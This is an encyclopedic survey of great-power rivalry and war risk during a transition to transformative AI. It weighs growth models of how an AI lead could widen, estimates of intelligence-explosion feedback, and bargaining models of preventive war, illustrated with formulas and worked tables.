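# Great-power competition and the risk of war during a transition to transformative AI

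## The question and the three possible outcomes

Great-power competition over transformative AI is the rivalry among the strongest states, above all the United States and China, to build and use artificial intelligence that changes economic and military power at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. No AI has yet had effects on that scale. Economists, political scientists and computer scientists study the period when such AI might arrive because power could shift between states very quickly. They disagree about whether such a shift would end in war, agreement or an uneasy peace.

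The risk of war needs explaining, since the same technology could make every country richer. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, the researcher Carl Shulman supposes AI that does the work of top professionals on about 20 watts, the power a human brain uses. A cent of electricity would then buy medical advice or research that now costs hundreds of dollars. Growth would depend on how fast machines could build more machines, and would no longer be limited by the number of human workers. Each person could afford the equivalent of a staff of hundreds. But a country that held back from using AI could soon face rivals with economies 10, 100 and then 1,000 times the size of its own.

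Safety from other states depends on relative strength, so a country can grow richer and lose security at the same time. Suppose one economy doubles while its rival's grows a hundredfold. The smaller country's citizens are richer than before, but unless something other than economic size protects them, their army can't stop the rival's. The rival's government might promise to leave them alone, but nobody could enforce that promise later. Theorists of war call this a commitment problem. Leaders who see it coming have a reason to act while they are still strong.

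*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that states have gone to war before because they feared a rival's decisive gain in power. It also gives reasons to doubt that they would do so over AI: officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks might not be enough to stop a rival, and both countries at the frontier of AI have nuclear weapons. Yet the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and a government might run that risk again if it saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself.

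The AI race would lead to war only if it gave leaders a new reason to use force and deterrence also failed, argues Karl Mueller of RAND, an American policy research organisation, in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. Deterrence means persuading an opponent not to attack, either because the attack looks unlikely to succeed or because the losses from retaliation would outweigh the gains.

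### The main terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches skilled people at nearly all cognitive work. Superintelligence is AI that is far better than the best people at nearly all such work. Both terms describe what a system can do, while "transformative" describes its effects on economies and armies, which may come years later. Mueller assumes that militaries and major economies would need more than a few years to absorb AGI once it existed.

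Specialists disagree about when AGI will arrive and what the term covers. In that 2025 volume, Miles Brundage, a specialist in AI policy, predicted that by the end of 2027 AI would do almost every economically valuable task done on a computer better and more cheaply than people. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, put full AGI 15 to 30 years away. James Fearon, whose work on the causes of war appears in later sections, used "AGI" for everything from current language models to superintelligence, because other writers had claimed that all of them would bring a military revolution.

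An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which AI takes over AI research and each generation designs a better successor, sharply accelerating progress. Many writers expect this to be how an actor would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all others. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" in *Superintelligence* (2014). According to *Superintelligence 7*, Katja Grace's (2014) summary of the relevant chapter, his test is whether an actor has advantages "sufficient for complete world domination".

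That requires much more than being ahead. Grace points out that AI could outperform the rest of humanity combined without making anyone master of the world, if many different parties controlled the copies. In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, the blogger Pimpale counts only an ability that its holder could plausibly bring itself to use, which for a democracy excludes a pathogen that kills 99 per cent of humanity.

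Any state seeking such a lead over a nuclear power must contend with that power's second-strike capability, which is the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still answer with a devastating one. Nuclear powers protect this capability partly by hiding missiles in submarines. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company OpenAI, uses a thought experiment to show how faster science could erode it. If AI made research on undersea sensing advance ten times as fast by 2030, the field would make a century's progress by 2040. The US Navy plans to build twelve Columbia-class submarines. Before the last of them was first deployed, detection science would be fifty years past the level otherwise expected at the end of that submarine's life. The tenfold figure is an assumption, and a navy would still have to turn the science into sensors that work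 across whole oceans.

A preventive attack, such as bombing a rival's data centres two years before they could produce superintelligence, is made because the attacker expects the rival to be stronger later. A pre-emptive attack, such as hitting missiles that seem about to launch, answers an assault that leaders think is imminent. Mueller notes that pre-emptive war may be legal, while preventive war usually is not. Writers on AI often blur the distinction. Brundage, for example, uses "preemptive war" for a war to stop a rival's AI programme, which is preventive by Mueller's definition.

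Strategic stability exists between rivals when neither expects to gain by striking first, even in a crisis. It depends on beliefs as well as weapons, because leaders who wrongly think a rival is about to neutralise their missiles may attack first.

### Three outcomes and what each requires

The rivalry could settle into treaties that AI helps to keep, a decisive victory by one side, or a balance in which defence holds.

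A treaty needs verification, the means by which its parties check that the others comply. Shulman and Armstrong (2011) thought verification was harder for AI than for nuclear weapons, which require rare materials and large specialised plants, whereas AI research needs only skilled people and computers. That contrast has partly weakened, because training the most advanced models now takes enormous quantities of specialised chips. Brundage thinks inspectors could track the chip supply chain and the data centres. Better tracking does not remove a problem that Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe identify in the same volume. Civilian and military AI are often functionally identical, so inspectors close enough to tell them apart would also see military and commercial secrets.

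A treaty must also outlast a shift in power. Governments can punish an ordinary violation after they discover it, but Shulman and Armstrong argue that a state which secretly set off an intelligence explosion might grow too strong for sanctions to hurt. Other governments would therefore have to detect the cheating before the state gained that strength. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how the United States could reassure rivals who fear an American lead, sets a less demanding standard for how long a promise must last. Rivals need to trust it only until their situation changes, for instance because they gain strategic advantages of their own.

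Decisive victory requires that one side can disarm the others, or outgrow them so far that resistance is hopeless, without suffering losses it can't bear. The argument that this is possible depends on the speed of technological progress. The first five nuclear powers tested their first bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964. Shulman and Armstrong argue that if AI compressed decades of weapons research into months, much shorter gaps than those would leave the laggard many generations of technology behind, and a state that far ahead might be able to disarm a nuclear rival safely. A lead of only one generation would probably not be enough.

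Fearon doubts that any lead would be enough. To escape nuclear retaliation, the leader would need either a first strike that destroys virtually every enemy weapon or a nearly perfect defence, and the other side could respond with decoys, hidden warheads or bombs smuggled into cities. A larger economy would not substitute for either. North Korea has 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a minuscule economy, yet its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon and Shulman and Armstrong disagree largely about how much time the defender would have. Fearon assumes the defender would see the danger and adapt, often with means that need no AGI, while Shulman and Armstrong picture a lead that opens faster than the defender can respond.

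The leader would also have to keep its technology to itself. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who contributed a reply to Grace's summary, observes that new technologies usually spread because their owners gain more by selling them than by hoarding them. He estimates that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. A great power has far more money and would need a much smaller jump, so his estimate applies better to companies than to states. His point about the spread of technology applies to both, though he grants that in wartime a single country or coalition may keep a technology to itself.

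Under defensive stability, no state can gain by attacking, even without trust or a treaty. This must hold for both the leader, which might otherwise press its advantage, and the laggard, which might otherwise strike before the gap widens. Whether it holds depends largely on the offence–defence balance, which is how much an attacker must spend to overcome each unit of a defender's spending. Fearon guesses that AI would favour defence on land, because troops trying to take territory would have to cross open ground under better surveillance and more accurate fire.

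Sabotage is a harder case because an attacker can choose the weakest target among an AI industry's laboratories, power lines, chip factories, software and staff. Mueller adds that low odds of success do not deter an attacker when the attack costs almost nothing. Defensive stability therefore requires that attacks usually fail, and also that they are expensive or that victims can trace and punish them.

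These outcomes can follow one another or coexist. A period in which attacking is not worthwhile could give negotiators time to work out a treaty, and a treaty could break down and lead to a race. Shulman and Armstrong suggest that a power which gained a decisive advantage from early AI might use it to enforce safety rules on everyone, so victory would lead to something like a treaty. The world could also divide, with the leader able to dominate states without nuclear weapons while nuclear-armed states continue to resist.

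War could interrupt any of the three outcomes. By analogy with the stock-market "flash crash" of 2010, Brundage describes a "flash war" in which automated systems on both sides respond to each other's moves before anyone can stop them. Mueller assumes that wars do not start by accident and cites strong historical evidence. But that evidence comes from conflicts in which people had time to decide, so we can learn little from it about a conflict that machines escalate in seconds, which nobody has yet seen.

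War through misjudgement has more precedent. Kreps thinks the years before AGI are more dangerous than its arrival, because governments will be guessing at each other's progress. She concludes that fast, visible development might be safer than slow, secretive development. Brundage replies, in effect, that haste makes companies and states cut corners on safety. Kreps's remedy also depends on rivals letting each other see their progress, but competition gives them reason to hide it.

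### Where the question came from

The problem first arose with the atomic bomb. From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had it, and American officials knew that the Soviet Union was working on its own. Some of them, including senior officers, argued for a preventive war before the Soviet arsenal became usable. Pimpale recounts that the idea never got beyond a strategy exercise and that President Eisenhower recoiled from the likely death toll. The United States also proposed the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have put atomic energy under an international authority. According to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, the plan failed when Stalin recognised that the American side could outvote him. Preventive war, monopoly and international control were all options within a few years of the first bomb, but the outcome was mutual deterrence, which nobody had planned.

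The statistician I. J. Good described the intelligence explosion in 1965, but the idea had little contact with the study of war until Shulman (2009), *Arms control and intelligence explosions*. At the time, some writers wanted regulation to slow AI down, and others replied that competition between countries would defeat such regulation, as it had defeated attempts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Shulman asked how far the nuclear comparison held. Two years later, he and Stuart Armstrong concluded that states would gain more from controlling AI than they had from controlling nuclear weapons, but would find it harder to coordinate. In 2014, Bostrom's book named the feared outcome and brought it to a much larger readership.

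Security institutions began to take the question seriously in 2025. In February Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND published a paper on the national security problems of AGI. In March Mitre (2025) presented the question to a US Senate subcommittee in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*. He asked what the government would do if a company announced a model equal to a million programmers, each as capable as the top 1 per cent. Three of the five problems bear directly on great-power war: sudden "wonder weapons", a shift in the global balance of power, and strategic instability. The other two are weapons of mass destruction in the hands of non-experts and AI that acts on its own.

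The volume by Kreps and colleagues followed in September, commissioned by RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. It brought in scholars from a field that had studied nuclear deterrence for eighty years, and they changed the argument. Bostrom and Shulman had mostly asked what would follow if someone gained a decisive advantage. But Fearon asked whether anyone could gain one against a country with well-hidden nuclear weapons, and Mueller asked what leaders would do if they merely believed someone could.

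### Evidence about an event that has not happened

No state has been through a transition to transformative AI, so all the evidence is indirect. Mathematical models of growth and bargaining show what follows from their assumptions, not whether those assumptions are true. Technical studies can estimate whether sensors would find submarines or interceptors would stop missiles. But, as Fearon stresses, nobody can rehearse a disarming strike on a nuclear power, so even a very capable AI would have no real data from which to calculate the odds of success. Current wars provide real data, but about much weaker AI. History shows what frightened governments actually did, though over technologies that differ from AI in ways that may matter. Exercises address the subject more directly, but without real stakes. In the series that Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) describe in *Infinite Potential*, participants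 work through an invented AGI crisis with a simulated National Security Advisor. None of the security leaders and other specialists whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed claimed to be able to predict this future. Trials of monitoring tools can establish that a device detects what it should, but not that Beijing or Washington would allow it into their facilities. The two governments' conduct so far is the most direct evidence of their intentions, but neither has yet had to decide whether to let the other pull decisively ahead.

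## Growth models: how far a lead in AI could widen

A country that starts slightly ahead in AI could finish far ahead if AI brings increasing returns to scale, meaning that doubling all inputs more than doubles output. Size itself then becomes an advantage. Such returns could arise in three places.

One way a lead in AI could widen is through copying trained models. A developer can train a model once and then run it on every chip it owns, whereas each human professional has to spend years learning the same skills. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that once AI matches expert AI researchers at today's running costs, the chips a single leading developer already has could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies now employ.

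A lead in AI could widen through copying, AI research and production in general. Copying AI systems favours whoever has the most chips. In AI research, better AI speeds up the work that produces the next AI. In production, a country with capable robots could spend its output on more machine labour, which would produce more output to spend the same way. These last two are feedback loops, and they could make growth itself speed up.

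### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Modern economies have grown roughly exponentially, by a fairly steady percentage each year. If two countries grow by the same percentage, their relative sizes never change. Under hyperbolic growth, the percentage rises as the economy gets bigger. In the simplest version the growth rate is k times output, and output after t years is

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − kY0t)

where Y0 is the starting output and k is the strength of the feedback. Suppose two countries start with outputs of 30 and 20, and k is 0.001. At first the larger country grows at 3 per cent a year and the smaller at 2 per cent.

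| Year | Larger country | Smaller country | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 20 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 43 | 25 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 75 | 33 | 2.3 |
| 30 | 300 | 50 | 6 |
| 33 | 3,000 | 59 | 51 |

In year 30 the denominator is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 for the larger country and 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 for the smaller, so their outputs are 300 and 50. The ratio between them has risen from 1.5 to 6, whereas it would have stayed at 1.5 if both had grown at a steady 3 per cent. The formula gives the larger country infinite output a few months after year 33, so it can only describe a phase of growth that ends when energy, materials or ideas run short.

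The smaller country keeps growing, but it stays about 17 years behind the larger one. It reaches the larger country's starting output of 30 after about 17 years. The gap widens because the larger country grows more in each successive 17-year period. In reality, this would happen only if growth accelerated and the follower could not shorten its delay by copying.

### How quickly machines could multiply

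The world economy now doubles about every 15 years. In his 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman argues that after AGI it could double in well under a year, and eventually every few months. His argument rests on how soon a machine could pay for its own replacement. An Nvidia H100 chip costs about $30,000 and, by his estimate, has roughly the computing power of a human brain. With software good enough to do work worth $100 an hour, it would earn the price of another chip in 300 hours. An industrial robot costing $50,000 to $100,000 could replace several factory workers if it had a skilled enough controller, and would pay for itself within a year. In sunny deserts, the best solar panels already generate the energy used to make them in about eight months. Much faster copying is physically possible, since duckweed doubles in a couple of days and cyanobacteria in as little as 12 hours.

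Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, objected that large and complicated organisms reproduce more slowly than small ones, and that an industrial economy is more complicated than any organism. Shulman answered that scarce food explains much of the difference. Chickens bred for growth and given unlimited feed reach an enormous size in six weeks. Humans are also slow to reproduce because every child has to learn everything from scratch.

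Shulman's payback times are for single products at close to today's prices. A whole economy can double only as fast as the slowest-growing of its mines, power lines and chip factories. He grants that rapid expansion would push costs up. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the most advanced chips, had sales of about $70 billion in 2022 and owned about $100 billion of plant and equipment. It could not have paid for a second set of factories out of one year's sales without charging far more. He thinks the value of the work the chips did would cover the higher price.

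Most economists disagree with Shulman. By his account, the great majority give very low odds to growth of even 30 per cent a year. Their main argument is that the parts of the economy that don't improve become bottlenecks. When one part becomes vastly more productive, its products get cheap and the other parts come to dominate spending, which is known as the Baumol effect. Farming once made up most of the economy and is now a small part of it, so further gains in farming add little. Computers do billions of times as much arithmetic as human clerks once did, but incomes have not grown by anything close to that factor.

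Shulman replies that many economists who raise this objection are picturing AI that still can't manage a firm, sell a product or move a box. If AI and robots could do every job that people do, human labour would no longer limit growth, and many of the economists' own models would then produce explosive growth. This is a good answer for anyone who accepts the premise, but it means that his forecast depends on robots as well as AGI, and AI has so far progressed much less in robotics than in language. While computers could do only some tasks, doubling the world's computing power raised the computer industry's revenue by about a fifth of a doubling.

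Adoption has been slow too. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives surveyed expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three. Their answers concern systems that cannot replace most workers, so they are weak evidence about systems that could. Political resistance might last longer. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects. Shulman expects industry to move to places that welcome construction, as it did to Dubai. If he is right, a great power that restricted building at home would slow its own growth more than the world's.

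### How strong the AI research feedback is

Economists also point to diminishing returns in research. The easy discoveries come first, so each further advance takes more work. Data on this exist for AI research, where the usual measure, r, is the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles when total research effort doubles. If AI does all the research and r is above 1, each advance adds more than enough research effort to offset the greater difficulty of the next, so progress accelerates. If r is below 1, the added effort is not enough and progress slows.

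Chan and colleagues rely on estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who looked at three subfields of AI research and found central values of r between 1.2 and 1.9. If AI took over all AI research and r stayed in that range, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. A year's progress at today's rate would then take about five weeks, and a rival six months behind would trail by five years of progress at today's rate. But researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Nobody yet knows whether experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. If they do, Chan and colleagues say, the limited data suggest that software alone could not cause such a rapid acceleration.

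Full automation has not happened, so Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the AI of 2026 is already good enough to sustain the loop. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many tests. Software efficiency and research inputs have each roughly tripled every year, which puts r at about 1. Multiplying efficiency by 2.7 adds about 6.5 points to the index, so the loop sustains itself only if each extra point raises research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent. Engineers at the AI company Anthropic went from no clear benefit in early 2025 to a self-reported fourfold gain in productivity some 16 points later. That is about 9 per cent a point, which is less than the loop needs. The true figure is probably lower still, since people tend to overrate such gains, but Cunningham and colleagues think it is rising.

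The newest estimate, in Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), divides the feedback into efficiency, which is how much research AI produces per chip on the tasks it can do, and capability, which is the share of research tasks it can do at all. Making a limited model more efficient doesn't help with tasks it can't do, just as no number of first-year students can replace an outstanding researcher. Making a model more versatile without making it more efficient spreads the same chips over more tasks. An intelligence explosion therefore requires returns above 1 on both measures, and the lower return determines its speed.

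Tadepalli estimates returns of 3.45 for capability (95 per cent interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). He ran simulations that drew each input at random from its plausible range, and 49 per cent ended in an explosion. The split is nearly even largely because the rate at which efficiency improves is uncertain. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency gains exploded, compared with 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest. Published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten, and AI companies hold much of the data that would settle it. The model leaves out the computing power needed for training and experiments, so the real odds of an explosion could be lower.

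These results are compatible because Ho and Whitfill's values matter only after full automation, Cunningham and colleagues describe the present, and Tadepalli extends recent trends. The results draw on overlapping data, so an error in the shared figures would affect them all.

Even explosive progress in software might not spread to the rest of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues think AI is more likely to accelerate first in fields such as coding and mathematics, where a machine can check its own answers. A country could then be far ahead in AI research for some time without being far ahead in making steel, ships or missiles.

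### Could one country outgrow the rest?

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asks whether the leading country could come to produce nearly all of the world's output without attacking anyone. His argument starts from hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises as the economy gets larger. He thinks output would have to double about every two years before one country could approach that share. At that rate, a rival 14 years behind would be seven doublings behind and have less than a hundredth of the leader's output.

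The first is trade, because a country's growth depends on all the economies it trades with. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if it traded with nobody while everyone else traded freely, the others would form an economy three times its size and outgrow it. To outgrow the rest, a country or trading bloc must start with more than half of world output. Davidson thinks AI could raise the American share above that level. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold around the Industrial Revolution, and if the ratio of American to foreign output rose as much, from 1:3 to 8:3, the American share would be about 70 per cent. The comparison is loose, since his British figures run from 1500 to 1900 and start at 1 per cent. But the United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

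No country is self-sufficient, either. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Davidson supposes a sudden end to trade would cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. A leader with more than half of world output would still have more than half, and if its economy doubled every year it would soon recover. It might also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw to get better terms. But he assumes every country would lose the same share of its output. A leader that relied on foreign factories might lose more than its suppliers did.

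Members of a winning bloc might also worry about the precedent. If 51 people out of 100 can join together and leave the other 49 behind, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc. Davidson thinks that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a single country would not face the problem because its government could stop any part from breaking away.

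He takes the spread of technology more seriously. Followers can buy, copy or steal what a leader has to discover. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model partly by copying and improving American training methods. Just by announcing its o1 model, OpenAI made similar systems easier to build. A model's customers can train their own models on its answers, and anyone who gets hold of a robot can take it apart.

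Commercial interest would speed up the spread of AI technology to other countries. AI supplies cognitive work, but most of the world's factories and manual workers are outside the United States. American AI companies would compete to sell their services to, say, German manufacturers, who would then build the new robots in Germany. To prevent this, Washington would have to forbid many profitable sales, and American companies might lose the customers to Chinese ones. Davidson tentatively concludes that the leader could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks the most likely version is an American-led bloc that expands its restrictions on exporting chips to authoritarian countries.

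### Whether copying could keep up

Davidson may overrate how much copying would help rivals. A counter-argument associated with *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) is that people leak, spy and copy at human speed, while the leader's progress would no longer be limited to that speed. If AI made the leader's research 100 times as fast, and a rival's engineers still needed a year to reverse-engineer a new product, the leader would make a century's progress at the old rate in that year. Spying would also get harder, because few or no humans would know the secrets worth stealing.

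A follower with good AI of its own could copy faster. If its systems copied ten times as fast as human engineers, the year's work would take about five weeks, in which the leader would make ten years' progress. With AI as good as the leader's, the follower might copy faster than the leader invents, because it starts with a finished example. To stop the ratio between the two economies from widening, a follower must shorten its delay as fast as the leader's doubling time shrinks. A follower one doubling behind has half the leader's output, whether a doubling takes 15 years or a month. If it takes a month, the follower would have to copy everything that mattered within a month to keep that ratio.

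No historical case tests whether a follower could catch up when AI does the engineering. Japan and China caught up quickly in the twentieth century, but human engineers did the work on both sides. The follower's lag in AI matters more than how well the leader guarded its secrets, and a lead of a few months could be decisive or trivial depending on how much AI speeds up further AI research. If software progress slowed before the leader had built much new industry, the follower would get another chance, since it could then catch up in AI while most of the factories were still to be built.

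How far a lead could widen also depends on how fast industry grows, and Davidson's estimates are more cautious than Shulman's. He expects the stock of factories and machines to double in about a year just after AGI. He imagines a company with $1 trillion of physical capital and a temporary monopoly on the best AI. If its capital doubled every month, it would pass the rest of the world's $400 trillion in nine months. If its capital doubled every year, this would take nearly nine years, and the company would probably have lost its monopoly by then.

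### Space, and what the models leave out

Growth on Earth would eventually reach its limits, and followers could then catch up. Davidson suggests that a leader might prevent this by claiming resources in space, since less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. If a country with 90 per cent of world output took 90 per cent of the solar system's energy, its temporary lead would become permanent. Its share would grow further only if arriving first let it take more than 90 per cent, and Davidson leaves open whether it would.

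The growth models leave out armies and politics, which Forethought does deliberately. So they can't show that a country with 90 per cent of world output could dictate to a nuclear power, which Fearon's example of North Korea gives reason to doubt. They also can't show that rivals would let the gap open. A ban on technology sales, or a gradual withdrawal from trade, would be visible long before it widened the gap much. In the worked example, the smaller country's output is 44 per cent of the larger one's in year 20 and 17 per cent in year 30. The formula assumes that the smaller country's government does nothing in between, but that government could see the trend and might seek a treaty, or attack while it still had the strength.

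## Models of bargaining and war: why a shift in power could lead to an attack

A government that sees a rival pulling ahead in AI can bargain instead of attacking. The rival has good reason to make concessions, since it would rather avoid a war while it is still weak. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) treats why governments fight when they could bargain as the central puzzle about war. Fighting destroys lives and property, so two governments that agreed on its likely result would both gain by settling on that result without fighting. An explanation of a war between rational governments therefore has to show why they couldn't make such a deal.

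Fearon imagines two states dividing $100. Either can start a war that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. Each side can therefore expect $30 from war, which is half of $100 minus the $20 cost. Both sides do better under any split that gives each of them more than $30, so the bargaining range runs from $30 to $70. This range exists because war is costly. More generally, suppose state A would win with probability p, and war would cost the two sides cA and cB, as shares of the prize. A prefers any share above p − cA to war, and B would rather let A have any share below p + cB than fight.

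An unequal balance of power moves this range but doesn't remove it. If A's chance of winning were 90 per cent, war would be worth $70 to A and less than nothing to B, so B would give up $70 or more to avoid it. The weaker side would get a poor deal but could expect to do worse by fighting, so a large lead in AI can't explain a war by itself.

### Secrets and bluffing

Governments can fail to reach a deal because each knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't. Suppose both sides in the $100 example think they have a 75 per cent chance of winning. Each then expects $55 from war, and no division of $100 gives both that much. They could in principle correct the mistake by comparing what they know. But a government that seems stronger gets better terms, so each has a motive to exaggerate its strength, and each discounts the other's claims.

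Revealing a military advantage can also destroy it. Before its war with Russia in 1904, Japan could not just announce how good its army was, because the Russians would not have believed it. If Japan had explained how it planned to win, the plan would have been less likely to work. Similarly, a government that proved it could break into a rival's military network would show the rival what to repair.

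Oscar Delaney's *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence. He points out that satellite images give a fair idea of a data centre's capacity but not of the algorithms running inside it. Outsiders will know even less if developers start keeping their best models for internal use. A spy in the rival's leading project would help fill this gap, so espionage could sometimes make war less likely.

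### The commitment problem

Two governments can also go to war even when they agree about who would win, now and later. The rising state can offer generous terms today, but nobody can make it keep them once it is stronger. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) gives a general condition for when this leads to war, and a simple version of that condition uses only a few quantities.

Suppose two states divide a benefit worth 1 every year. They value next year's benefit at δ times this year's, where δ is between 0 and 1, so the whole stream is worth 1/(1 − δ), or 10 if δ = 0.9. The winner of a war takes the whole stream permanently. The rising state would win with probability p1 this year and p2 from next year on. War causes a one-time loss of cD for the declining state and cR for the rising state.

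If the declining state attacks now, it can expect

(1 − p1)/(1 − δ) − cD

If it waits, the rising state can let it have all of this year's benefit and promise it a share of later ones. But from next year the rising state could get p2/(1 − δ) − cR by fighting, so nobody would believe a promise to accept less than that. The most that waiting can be worth to the declining state is therefore

1 + δ[1/(1 − δ) − p2/(1 − δ) + cR]

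It attacks if attacking is worth more than this. Rearranging gives

δp2 − p1 > (1 − δ)(cD + δcR)

The left side measures how far power shifts in one year, and the right side reflects what the two states save by not fighting. War follows when the shift is too large for those savings to offset. The table assumes an even contest at the start (p1 = 0.5) and sets δ = 0.9.

| Case | Left side | Right side | Value of attacking | Most that waiting can give | Result |
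|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p2 = 0.9, war costs each side 1 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 4.0 | 2.8 | War |
| p2 = 0.9, war costs each side 2 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 3.0 | 3.7 | Peace |
| p2 = 0.7, war costs each side 1 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 4.0 | 4.6 | Peace |

In the top row, war leaves each state with an expected 4, while a permanent even split would give each 5, so both would prefer the split. But from the second year the rising state could get 8 by fighting, so it would not settle for 5, and the declining state knows this in advance.

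The declining state in this model attacks because, as Fearon puts it, it fears the peace it will have to accept later, not because it expects an invasion. His example is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq would not have invaded the United States even if it had gone on from Kuwait to conquer Saudi Arabia, but it would have controlled enough oil to drive hard bargains with a country that needed it. A government could likewise fear a rival with superintelligence even if it didn't think the rival planned to attack.

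The outcome also depends on how quickly power shifts. Suppose the rising state's chance of winning still goes from 0.5 to 0.9, but in four yearly steps of 0.1. It can then give the declining state the whole benefit for four years before it becomes too strong to be trusted to keep its promise. Waiting is now worth up to about 4.8 to the declining state, against 4 for attacking, so a peaceful deal exists. The growth models matter because some imply that AI would shift the balance of power over decades, and others within a year or two.

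"Peace" in the table means only that a peaceful deal is possible. The calculation assumes that the rising state, once strong, keeps no more than it could win by fighting and gives the other side everything saved by avoiding war. In Fearon's own version of the model, the rising state instead makes all the demands and leaves its opponent barely willing to accept them. Under that assumption, all three rows end in war. With costs of 1 each, war would be avoided only if the rising state's chance of winning rose no higher than about 0.57. Real negotiations would probably fall between these two extremes.

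### Surprise attacks and the cost of deterrence

An advantage from striking first can have the same effect as growth. In the $100 example, if whichever side attacks by surprise has a 75 per cent chance of winning, starting a war is worth $55 to either state. The two states would need at least $110 between them to hold back, so no division of $100 can satisfy both. Powell explains this as another shift in power, because a state that keeps talking gives its opponent the chance to strike first.

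Fearon doubts that an advantage to attacking first often causes a war by itself. European leaders believed strongly in attacking first in July 1914, but they had already lived at peace for years with the same weapons. He thinks the advantage more often narrows the bargaining range, so that a smaller misjudgement is enough to start a war. AI could increase the advantage quickly if it produced cyberattacks that worked only against an unprepared opponent, and states would then lack the reassurance of having lived at peace with the same weapons.

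War can also look attractive when keeping the peace is too expensive. Powell shows that if two states are patient enough, at least one of them prefers war once deterring each other takes a larger share of their resources than a war would destroy. In 1953, President Eisenhower wrote to his Secretary of State that the cost of staying ahead of the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. A permanent AI race could become a similar burden, though data centres, unlike missiles, also earn money.

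### The assumptions behind the condition

The condition for preventive war assumes that each state is a single rational decision-maker. It also assumes that both sides know the odds of victory in both periods, care only about average results, and expect a war to settle the dispute completely. In the model, they can divide the benefit however they like, and no outside power can enforce an agreement.

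The last of these assumptions causes the problem, and the others are easier to relax. If a prize can't be divided, two states could draw lots for it, with odds matching their chances in a war, instead of fighting. Powell observes that the loser might refuse to honour the draw, which is the commitment problem again. The result also depends heavily on patience. With δ at 0.5, the left side of the condition is negative, so the declining state doesn't attack, however little it would lose by fighting. A leader who cares mainly about the next couple of years has little reason to fight over a decline that comes later.

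Treating a state as one decision-maker leaves out domestic politics and, in the case of AI, private companies. Powell describes a government that starts a war because victory would help it stay in power, even though its country would be better off without the war. According to IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, the assumption of a single decision-maker is somewhat accurate for China, but in the United States many independent companies make key decisions about AI. A president might sincerely promise restraint and then find that the companies had already gone further than the promise allowed. IAPS expects that Washington would take more control if China began to sabotage American projects.

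The condition also takes the rise in power as given, although governments could bargain over the rise itself. A limit on AI development that held p2 at 0.7 would work like the last row of the table, removing the reason for attacking without requiring a much stronger state to keep its promises later. Both sides would need to be able to verify the limit while the balance of power was still close to even.

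### Superintelligence as an extreme case

Delaney thinks AI makes the commitment problem especially severe. Like Shulman and Armstrong, he argues that if a state with a decisive strategic advantage broke a treaty, other countries could not punish it. In his view, a country that developed superintelligence alone would have a more than 50 per cent chance of gaining such an advantage. Its rivals would then depend on its goodwill, so he sees a strong self-interested case for them to attack it first. He calls this a pre-emptive war, though by Mueller's definition it would be preventive.

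If the advantage were certain, p2 would be 1 and the superintelligent state would lose almost nothing in a later war, so it could make no believable promise about any year after the first. In the worked example, waiting would be worth 1 to the declining state and attacking would be worth 5 − cD. The declining state would attack unless its losses from the war, cD, were at least 4, or two-fifths of the value of everything in dispute.

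A nuclear war would do far more damage than that, so by these numbers a government that expected a preventive attack to turn nuclear would not launch one. Delaney's argument is stronger for attacks that stay below the nuclear level, such as the sabotage that advocates of mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) propose. It is also stronger for a government that expects its rival to destroy it, because the model sets the worst outcome of peace at zero, and leaders who feared annihilation would rate that outcome far below zero.

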